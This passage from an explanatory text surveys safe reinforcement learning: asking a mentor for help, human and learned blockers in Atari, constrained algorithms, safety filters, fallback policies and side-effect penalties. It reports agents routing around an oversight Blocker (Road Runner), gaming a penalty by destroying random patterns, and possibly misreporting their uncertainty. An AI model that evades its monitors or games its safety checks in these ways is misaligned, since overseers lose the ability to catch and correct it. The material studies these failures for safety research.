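
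In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs if its only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They score the agent by its chance of getting through the whole run safely, which is the product of its chances at each step. Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another, so an agent that asks in only a few regions has to guess in the rest.

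The positive result also assumes that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor for help whenever the algorithm proposes an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar enough situation. As the run gets longer, the rate of asking goes to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe.

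The rate at which the agent asks for help can fall extremely slowly, though. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on queries over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for n = 1 is about 100,000 queries in a million steps, or one step in ten. For n = 10 it is about 72 per cent of steps, and the run would have to be about 4 trillion times longer to halve that rate. An agent might need much less help in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

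The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, which has infinitely many states, contains traps and never resets. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of queries both grow sublinearly.

This approach depends on the agent noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. The theorems assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic. He and his collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, and the best methods had moderate success. One of the best methods asked for help with a fixed probability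 at every step, which works in CoinRun because running to the wall wastes time but does no damage.

### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

A person can also watch the agent and intervene without being asked. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 on three Atari games, with two of them as overseers. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

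The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own defensive barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the bottom of the screen.

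In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the method failed to prevent it. The agent had a reason to die, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of that level, where it scored more than on the next. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote. The Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseers' labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but never to zero.

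A penalty without blocking also failed to eliminate catastrophes. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The other obstacle was human time, which increases as the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which comes to about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one observation in 100,000 showed one, collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days.

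Later work has tried to use the overseer's time better. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) combined interventions with demonstrations of the task. It also said the Atari experiment trained agents "without a single catastrophe", but this was true in only two of the three games. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several successors in robotics, including ThriftyDAgger, which uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in, and RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. In most of these systems, a person still has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop. Human takeover is still important because the second agent could have blind spots like the Road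 Runner Blocker's.

### When the mentor misses the danger

A mentor may not recognise danger either. The Atari overseers made labelling mistakes even though the researchers had kept their task easy by choosing catastrophes that a player could avert at the last moment. Many real disasters are harder to catch because they begin with an error made long before anyone can see the harm.

Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer. They accept that letting the mentor block actions is better if the mentor can recognise risky ones as they arise. But in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not object if an agent proposed it. For example, a cook who has never mixed two particular cleaning products may not know that they give off a poisonous gas. If asked to clean the kitchen, the cook will show the agent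 a safe method, but might still approve if the agent proposed mixing the products. Learning from what a mentor does therefore requires the mentor to know less about the dangers than relying on a veto does.

This answer works best for familiar tasks. An agent asks for help in situations that are new to it, and these may be new to the mentor too. If the mentor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making an irreparable choice at each step and the agent asks 100,000 times, the chance that at least one answer is disastrous is about 63 per cent. The guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor still holds, but it offers little protection, because a mentor who acted alone for a million steps would almost certainly have caused a disaster. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

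The problem gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than its mentor. If it does only what the mentor would do, it loses much of the benefit of its extra ability. If it goes further, the mentor's past behaviour no longer shows that its actions are safe, and the mentor may be unable to judge them. A capable agent might also choose not to ask for help. In the theorems, a fixed algorithm decides when to ask, whereas a trained agent has to learn when to ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals would probably misreport its uncertainty. He proposes asking for help as part of the training that gives an agent its goals, and does not expect this to catch an agent that already has the wrong ones.

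## Algorithms that learn under safety constraints

An agent needs some knowledge before it acts, and a mentor is one source of it. Many algorithms for safe exploration use other sources, such as a number that measures harm, a state or policy that designers know to be safe, or a rough model of how the world responds. Some adjust a penalty as the agent learns, which requires almost no prior knowledge but allows harm in the meantime. Others aim to prevent harm even during learning by expanding a set of safe states, replacing dangerous actions, or falling back on a safe policy, but most of these require designers to know more at the start.

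### Penalties that adjust themselves

The delivery robot switches from the risky route A to the safe route B when the penalty for a crash passes 20, a figure that its designer could not work out in advance. A multiplier method finds the figure by trial. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and after each round of training it updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

where d is the limit on cost and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent is below it. In mathematical terms, the method looks for the policy that maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d) while λ ≥ 0 moves to minimise the same quantity. J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, so researchers also call these Lagrangian methods.

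Suppose that d is 0.1, η is 60 and λ starts at 0. The robot takes A and averages 0.2 crashes per trip, so λ rises by 60 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 6 each round. The robot stays on A until λ reaches 24, then switches to B and stops crashing. This brings λ back down to 18, so the robot returns to A, and from then on it alternates between the two routes. Its long-run crash rate is 0.1, as the designer wanted, but it breaks the limit in every second round. Real training changes the policy more gradually, which makes these swings smaller, but λ still rises only after the agent has broken the limit.

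Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, tries to keep every new policy within the limit. Each update has three steps:

1. The algorithm collects data with the current policy and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
2. It considers only policies close to the current one, where these estimates should be roughly right.
3. Among those policies, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. If there is none, it reduces the cost first.

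A delivery robot that started on B would gradually take A more often, stopping at half of its trips. But it has to estimate the crash rate from its own trips. If it crashed on 15 of 100 trips on A, when the true rate is 20%, it would calculate that it could take A two-thirds of the time. Its true overall crash rate would then be 13.3%.

In both methods, the designer supplies a cost signal and a limit, and the agent learns to stay within the limit by incurring costs. Neither method needs a model of the world or a safe starting point.

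### The Safety Gym experiments

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared these methods in Safety Gym, their set of simulated environments. The agent controls one of three robots: Point (which turns and drives), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (which walks on four legs). It has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The obstacles are dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty give 18 constrained environments.

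Each step with any unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, however many objects the robot touched. An episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was 25, so a compliant robot could be in unsafe contact for 2.5 per cent of the time. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, during which an agent that exactly met the limit throughout would still take 250,000 unsafe steps. The cost also included only what the researchers had chosen to count. In the easier goal-reaching environments, the robot could hit a vase without adding to the cost.

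The researchers added a multiplier to each of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as fractions of the result for unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
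| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either multiplier method but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost, while the multiplier methods removed more than 97 per cent. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that stays within it, so by their standard CPO did worse. This contradicted the original results for CPO, and Ray and colleagues attributed it to errors in CPO's approximations. They used only three random seeds per experiment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warned that better tuning might improve any of the methods.

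The multipliers sometimes kept costs near the limit without producing an agent that could do the task. With the Doggo robot, PPO with a multiplier stayed close to the limit but earned no reward on average, although PPO without a constraint had learned to walk and do the tasks. An agent that achieves nothing can easily satisfy a cost limit. These results are for algorithms from 2019, but researchers still use the Safety Gym environments to test new algorithms.

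### Expanding a set of safe states

An agent can avoid learning from accidents if it has a safe place to start and knows how quickly danger can increase as it moves away. Suppose a rover gives each place a safety score, and a place is safe if its score is at least 1. The rover proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the score at its starting point several times. The average is 6, and the error is very probably no more than 1, so the lower bound is 5.
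2. Its designers know that the score cannot change by more than 2 per metre. At a distance of x metres, the score is therefore at least 5 − 2x.
3. This is at least 1 as long as x ≤ (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so the rover certifies everything within 2 metres as safe.
4. It drives to the edge of the certified area and measures again. If the lower bound there is 3, it can certify another metre beyond.

In general, if l(s′) is the lower bound at a place s′ that the agent has already certified, L is the maximum slope and h is the threshold, the agent certifies a new place s when

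l(s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ h.

The upper bounds show which places might still turn out to be safe, so the agent can measure where it is most likely to expand the safe set. A place must also have a safe path in and a safe path out.

The result depends heavily on the maximum slope the designers assume. If the score can really change by 3 per metre, a place 2 metres away that the rover has certified could have a score of −1. If the designers cautiously assume a slope of 8, the rover certifies only half a metre and may make little progress. Even with the right slope, the rover may never reach a safe plain on the far side of a ravine, because it cannot certify a path across.

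Most methods of this kind estimate the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their program keeps running totals for each cell of a grid and, after each new measurement, updates only the cells within a fixed radius. The computation per measurement therefore stays constant however long the rover explores.

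The method has a wider margin of error than a Gaussian process. Repeated measurement reduces the part of the margin that comes from noise, but averaging over neighbouring cells adds an error of up to the maximum slope times the radius, which more data can't remove. The method therefore expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements.

Murali and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Their rover never entered an unsafe cell and earned a mean reward of 0.981 with its final policy. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one violation and earned 0.567. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time with the new method and 10.73 seconds with the earlier one.

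The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so these figures must be counts of something else, perhaps combinations of a cell and an action. The earlier method also used a rule that stops its expansion early, which would tend to make its safe set smaller. The reduction in time is the clearer result, and it matters for a rover with a small onboard computer.

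### From safe places to safe policies

Certifying positions one by one suits a map divided into a grid, but a robot arm with several joints has far too many possible positions for that. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) instead expands a set of safe policies. The ActSafe algorithm learns a model of how actions change the state and tracks which models are still consistent with the data. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these models.

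If the limit is 25 and a policy's expected cost could be anywhere from 5 to 30, depending on which model is right, ActSafe will not use that policy. If more data narrows the range to between 8 and 20, the policy joins the safe set. To gather that data, ActSafe's first phase runs whichever safe policy has the most uncertain effects, regardless of reward. Its second phase looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

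As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, using Gaussian processes as the model. It incurred no safety cost over ten episodes. A version that used the average model instead of the worst-case one earned more reward but incurred safety costs.

The researchers then tested ActSafe in Safety Gym, where the Point robot worked from camera images and the model was a set of neural networks. An untrained network can't predict which actions are unsafe, so they allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than three other algorithms, including CPO, and earned slightly less reward than the highest-scoring of them. The warm-up was less than 5 per cent of the data, and the researchers compare it to practice under supervision. But for a robot with nowhere safe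 to practise, those steps would be the most dangerous part of training.

Finding the worst model is hard, and when ActSafe uses neural networks, it only approximates the answer. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that avoids this search. It draws a set of models at random and accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly stricter limit under every one of them. If at least one of these models is close to the truth, the stricter limit covers the remaining difference, so the policy is also safe in reality.

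The number of models needed follows from a short calculation. If each random model has a probability p of being close enough to the truth, the chance that all M of them miss is (1 − p)^M. To keep this below δ, we need

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, this means 299 models. But p shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If each quantity has a one-in-ten chance of being close, then p is 0.01 for two quantities and 0.0001 for four, which requires about 30,000 models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but their proof does not apply with fewer models.

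SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe, which ignores reward during its first phase. SBSRL optimizes for reward from the start and only requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information. Exploration ends when no safe policy can gather that much. On the pendulum and the cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode over five runs and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

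### Replacing dangerous actions

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, without changing the agent's policy. The Blocker in the Atari experiments was a filter that learned from human overseers, but engineers more often build filters from a model of the machine.

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. The policy's next action would accelerate the car, leaving it 11 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second. It would then need 12.1 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. Control barrier functions generalise this idea. Engineers write down a function that is positive wherever the system is safe, and the filter allows only actions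 that keep it positive.

The filter works only if the model is right. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the same car needs 20 metres to stop. A filter that still uses the dry-road stopping distance would not intervene at 12 metres, when a crash is already unavoidable.

Filters are practical because engineers can add one to almost any learning algorithm. But a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad, as pointed out by As and colleagues. If the policy keeps proposing an action that the filter blocks, the agent keeps carrying out the same substitute and learns little. A filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find a good policy.

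Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, try to avoid both problems by shrinking risky actions instead of replacing them. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each part of an action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It chooses ρ to minimise

β × (predicted cost) − w × log ρ,

where β and w are weights that the designer sets. The logarithm stops the regulator from simply reducing every action to nothing. If the predicted cost is k times ρ, the best factor is w/(βk). With both weights at 1, an action with k = 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while an action with k = 0.5 is harmless enough to go through unchanged.

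This method needs no model of the machine, but it assumes that smaller actions are safer. The assumption held in the tests, where simulated walking and swimming robots incurred a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Dawood and colleagues cut the total cost during training by a factor of up to 126 compared with earlier algorithms. The assumption would be false for a car that has to swerve round a pedestrian, since a smaller turn of the wheel could cause an accident. The regulator also learns from the costs that the agent incurs, so it reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

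### Falling back on a safe policy

A filter that looks only one step ahead may replace an action too late. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a complete policy to fall back on. This policy is cautious and may be poor at the task, but designers have reason to believe it is safe. They might obtain it from a simulator or recorded data.

At every step, the algorithm, called SOOPER, adds up three amounts:

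- the cost that the agent has already incurred in this episode;
- the cost that the model predicts if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy;
- a surcharge for the model's uncertainty along that path.

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses. For example, with a limit of 10 and no discounting, an agent that has incurred a cost of 4, with a predicted cost of 3 and a surcharge of 2, has a total of 9 and may go ahead. If it has incurred 6 instead, the total is 11 and the fallback policy chooses. Once the agent has gathered more data and the surcharge has dropped to 0.5, the total in this second case is 9.5, so the agent may take the action.

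The agent learns mostly inside its own model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so that the range of permitted actions grows.

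Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators designed to differ from the test environment, then let SOOPER continue learning in the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout on all five tasks. On each task, its reward was about equal to or higher than that of any other algorithm that kept to the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it started from a policy trained only on 2 million recorded steps from Safety Gym.

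### What the guarantees assume

The table lists what the four algorithms from 2025 and 2026 guarantee and the assumptions their proofs require. Each guarantee may fail with a small probability set by the designer.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, As and colleagues | Expected cost within the limit in every episode; a nearly optimal policy, among those it can safely reach, after finitely many episodes | Smooth dynamics of limited complexity; random noise of a known kind; at least one policy known to be safe |
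| SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues | The same | The same, with a starting policy that is safe by some margin under every model plausible at the outset; enough sampled models |
| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost within the limit in every episode; total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Smooth dynamics with known bounds; a model whose margins of error are right; a fallback policy that, from every state, costs no more than the best safe policy |
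| CoLSAFE-MDP, Murali and colleagues | No unsafe state at any step; a nearly optimal policy within the safe area | Exact knowledge of where each action leads; a known maximum slope; a set of safe starting cells |

Three of these limit an average, so individual episodes can still go badly. Only the guarantee from Murali and colleagues covers every step, but it applies to the simplest kind of environment.

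The guarantees about reward can also be weak. In ActSafe's theorem, the number of exploratory episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. For the Murali method, at the settings used in the tests, "nearly optimal" means within a margin of more than 16 from the optimum, on a scale where an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would score 100.

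The main objection to all these guarantees is that they depend on a correct model, a known safe starting point and a measurable cost. A critic might add that designers who had all three would have little need for the agent to explore.

Experiments on real remote-controlled cars partly address this objection. Wendl and colleagues let SOOPER learn on a race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. SOOPER chose an action 60 times a second, despite delays in the car's controls and position measurements. Its fallback policy came from a simulator based on simple physics, which did not match the car exactly. Averaged over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and finished with about twice the reward of the fallback policy. Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a similar car in three runs, starting from recorded drives. SBSRL also improved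 on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction did worse on the safety measure.

So the model can be wrong, as long as the truth lies within its stated error margins. A starting policy can also be safe and still leave a lot to learn, as the doubled reward shows.

But the experiments provide only modest support for the theorems. Both cars used groups of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The networks can all agree and still be wrong, and the proofs do not cover that case. There were also few runs. Even if all five SOOPER runs stayed within the limit, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER also come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so independent tests would be valuable.

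The setting was also favourable. In the SBSRL experiment, cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, which is easy to measure and covers the only harm that mattered. Learning took place in separate episodes, each with a fresh start, and hitting a tyre did not end the experiment. Both teams name learning without resets, the situation in which traps are dangerous, as an unsolved problem.

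Engineers can meet these conditions well enough for the methods to be useful on a narrow physical task. They get harder to meet as an agent becomes more capable and its task broader. Its designers would need a cost function that includes every serious harm the agent could cause, and a fallback policy that can be followed safely from any situation the agent could get into.

Better optimisation could also weaken the safeguard. SOOPER trains its policy to earn reward without triggering the fallback, so training can steer it towards places where the model wrongly predicts a low cost. The surcharge protects the agent only where the model is uncertain, so it doesn't help where the model is confident and wrong. A more capable agent would be better at finding such places, much as the Road Runner agent found the gap in its Blocker. None of these experiments tested an agent strong enough to show how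 serious this problem would be.

### Use with language models

The experiments with ActSafe, SBSRL, SOOPER and the Murali method all involve physical control or movement on a grid. None involves training a language model, let alone a language model agent with access to files and tools.

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, applies a simpler form of the multiplier approach to language models. It trains one network to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. A multiplier then raises the weight on harm whenever the average harm score exceeds a limit. This restricts how harmful the content of a chatbot's answers is on average, but it does not guarantee that the model stays within the limit while it learns. The method was also not designed for the harm that an agent can do by running commands.

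Safe-set expansion would be much harder to transfer, because it depends on similar actions having similar results. A computer command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a single character from one that deletes everything on the disk. No useful maximum slope can be set for a change that abrupt, so the safety of one command is no evidence that the other is safe.

A fallback policy looks easier to adapt, since a software agent can often stop and hand the task back to a person, although stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may leave both unusable. Its designers would need a fallback that could finish or undo the move, and they would have to know before the agent began that the fallback worked.

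## Side effects and the impact penalty

An agent can stay within its cost limit throughout learning and still damage things that nobody listed. An impact penalty is meant to prevent this damage.

### The vase and the omelette

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

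Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible. If an agent breaks a vase on its way somewhere, the damage is a side effect, because the agent could have left the vase intact and arrived slightly later. When an agent makes an omelette, breaking the eggs is an intended effect, because the task requires it.

A ban on irreversible changes would therefore stop the agent from breaking the vase, but it would also stop the agent from making the omelette, however much reward the omelette would earn. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

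### What the penalty replaces

In symbols, the task part and the environment part of the ideal reward, which Lindner and colleagues distinguish, add up to the whole:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s).

For the cook, R_task covers the omelette and R_env covers the vases, the walls, the cat and everything else in the house. R_env is hard to write down because of the frame problem. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* compares this difficulty to one in the formal verification of software, where engineers have to list the many quantities a program does not change.

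A general substitute for R_env is plausible for two reasons. First, R_env, like a penalty for hitting a person, carries over between tasks. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over the furniture. Second, as the example of Alice's vases assumes, people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it, so most of R_env amounts to an instruction to leave things alone.

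The penalised reward at step t is

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ × d(s_t, b_t),

where R_spec is the reward that the designer managed to write down. The designer has three choices to make:

- The baseline, b_t, is the state with which the penalty compares the actual state, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing.
- The deviation measure, d, is the formula for how far the actual state lies from the baseline.
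- The scale factor, λ, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

The baseline and the deviation measure determine what counts as impact, and the scale factor determines how much reward the agent will give up to avoid it.

### How the scale factor works

Suppose the shortcut through the vase gains 1 in reward and causes a deviation of 0.2, while going round causes none. The agent goes round if 0.2λ is more than 1, so λ must be above 5. Suppose also that an omelette earns 50 and causes a deviation of 0.3. The agent makes it if 0.3λ is less than 50, so λ must be below about 167. Any λ between 5 and about 167 gives the right behaviour in both cases.

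If the omelette earns only 1.2, the agent makes it only when λ is below 4, so no factor works. The table shows each choice's value after the penalty. The agent makes a choice if its value is positive.

| Scale factor | Shortcut through the vase | Omelette that earns 50 | Omelette that earns 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 48.65 | −0.15 |
| 10 | −1 | 47 | −1.8 |
| 200 | −39 | −10 | −58.8 |

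The scale factor sets the penalty per unit of deviation. The shortcut that breaks the vase earns a reward of 5 per unit, the first omelette about 167 and the second 4. At a scale factor of 4.5, an agent that could make the second omelette therefore breaks the vase and makes no omelette. A single scale factor can separate wanted from unwanted changes only if every wanted change earns more reward per unit than every unwanted one.

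A designer could raise the reward for the omelette, but the agent would then do more damage, if necessary, to get it. With a reward of 50 and a factor of 10, the omelette is worth 47 after its own penalty, and each broken vase subtracts 2. If the agent could reach the kitchen only by breaking vases, it would break as many as 23.

Amodei and colleagues also mention giving the agent a fixed budget of impact. A single budget would fail in this example, because making the omelette causes more deviation than breaking the vase. Any budget large enough for the omelette would also let an agent on an errand break a vase.

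### Searching for a safe value

Designers rarely know these numbers in advance, so they find λ by trial. A cautious designer might start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider this method for very powerful AI systems and warn that it does not seem especially safe. The designer might lower λ a million times with no effect, and the next step could skip the safe range.

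Suppose the omelette earns 1.8, so the safe range runs only from 5 to 6. A designer who starts at 200 and goes down by 4 each time will see an idle agent at every setting down to 8. At the next setting, 4, the agent makes omelettes and breaks vases. The designer can then go back and try smaller steps because the mistake broke only a vase, but may not get that chance with an agent that can do irreparable damage.

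Armstrong and Levinstein also argue that there may be no safe range. If people learn that a powerful AI system has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. An agent that predicted this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents improve, because an agent that can predict the consequences of an ordinary action in more detail will find more deviation.

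Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight for each penalty by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each of their small grid worlds. They kept the value that scored best on a hidden performance function, which measured what the designers wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but a designer who had such a function could use it as the reward.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a penalty in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells persist or change by fixed rules. The penalty almost always reduced performance on the task, and no single penalty strength was clearly best. It also made one kind of side effect worse by giving the agent an incentive to destroy patterns that appeared at random, since this brought the world closer to its initial state.

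*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports a method that gradually raises the factor during training, by default from 0.001 to 0.1. If the penalty is too large too soon, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and settles on doing nothing. The cautious search, by contrast, starts high. Starting low is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would first learn the task with almost no protection against side effects.

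### When a smaller change does more harm

Even with a good scale factor, the penalty measures the size of a change, which may be a poor guide to the harm it does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the product, and each gives off different waste.

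Suppose two reactions each earn 10. One releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other releases 5 kilograms of harmless oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the toxic reaction is worth 10 − λ and the harmless one 10 − 5λ. The agent chooses the toxic reaction at every λ between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant down if λ is above 10. With no penalty it would be indifferent between the two, so the penalty can only make the outcome worse or stop production.

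The designer could instead weight each kind of waste by how harmful it is. But then somebody has to know which substances are toxic and write down the weights, and the penalty was supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

The penalty also discourages beneficial changes. If the plant's controller found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to, but the penalty would count the missing gas as impact. Amodei and colleagues accept that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say that the real aim is low *negative* impact, which designers cannot define in advance.

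The toxic waste example is a stronger objection than the lost benefits, because the plant's penalty makes a harmful choice more attractive. A designer might reasonably give up an occasional benefit to prevent a disaster. An impact penalty is a reasonable substitute for a measure of harm where larger changes usually do more damage, as with broken furniture, but a poor one where a small quantity of something can be deadly.

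### Inferring preferences from the initial state

An agent could instead try to learn which changes people object to. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* proposes an algorithm for this called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). For each reward function a person might have had, the algorithm calculates how that person would probably have acted and how likely those actions were to produce the state the agent finds. It looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely and combines it with the one the person specified.

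Suppose Alice has crossed a room five times, and that a person who did not care about the vase in it would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking it on each crossing. The chance that the vase is still intact is 1/32 if she does not care and nearly 1 if she does. A robot that initially thought both equally likely would become about 97 per cent confident that she cares after seeing the vase intact. But if Alice's route never went near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

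The researchers compared RLSP with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. One penalised any change in the features of the initial state, and the other penalised losing the ability to reach states. The table shows which methods behaved as intended when RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on changed features | Penalty on lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
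| A vase on the robot's shortest path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A moving toy train that the robot could break | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no specified reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| A train that needs a new battery, with a reward only for reaching a door | No | No | No | Yes |
| A vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the toy train test, the agent with a penalty on changed features immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery test, both penalties treated using up a battery as a side effect. RLSP inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because the initial state fitted both explanations.

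RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it. When the researchers made every starting place equally likely, the possible routes included some that passed the vase, and RLSP learned to avoid it.

A more serious gap is that RLSP can miss things that people value but did not arrange. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human activity, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems. A robot might also carry out an inferred task, such as harvesting apples, instead of the one Alice gave it.

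RLSP also needs hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the environment works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This extended the inference beyond grid worlds, but it tested copying a skill rather than avoiding side effects.

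### Asking which changes are allowed

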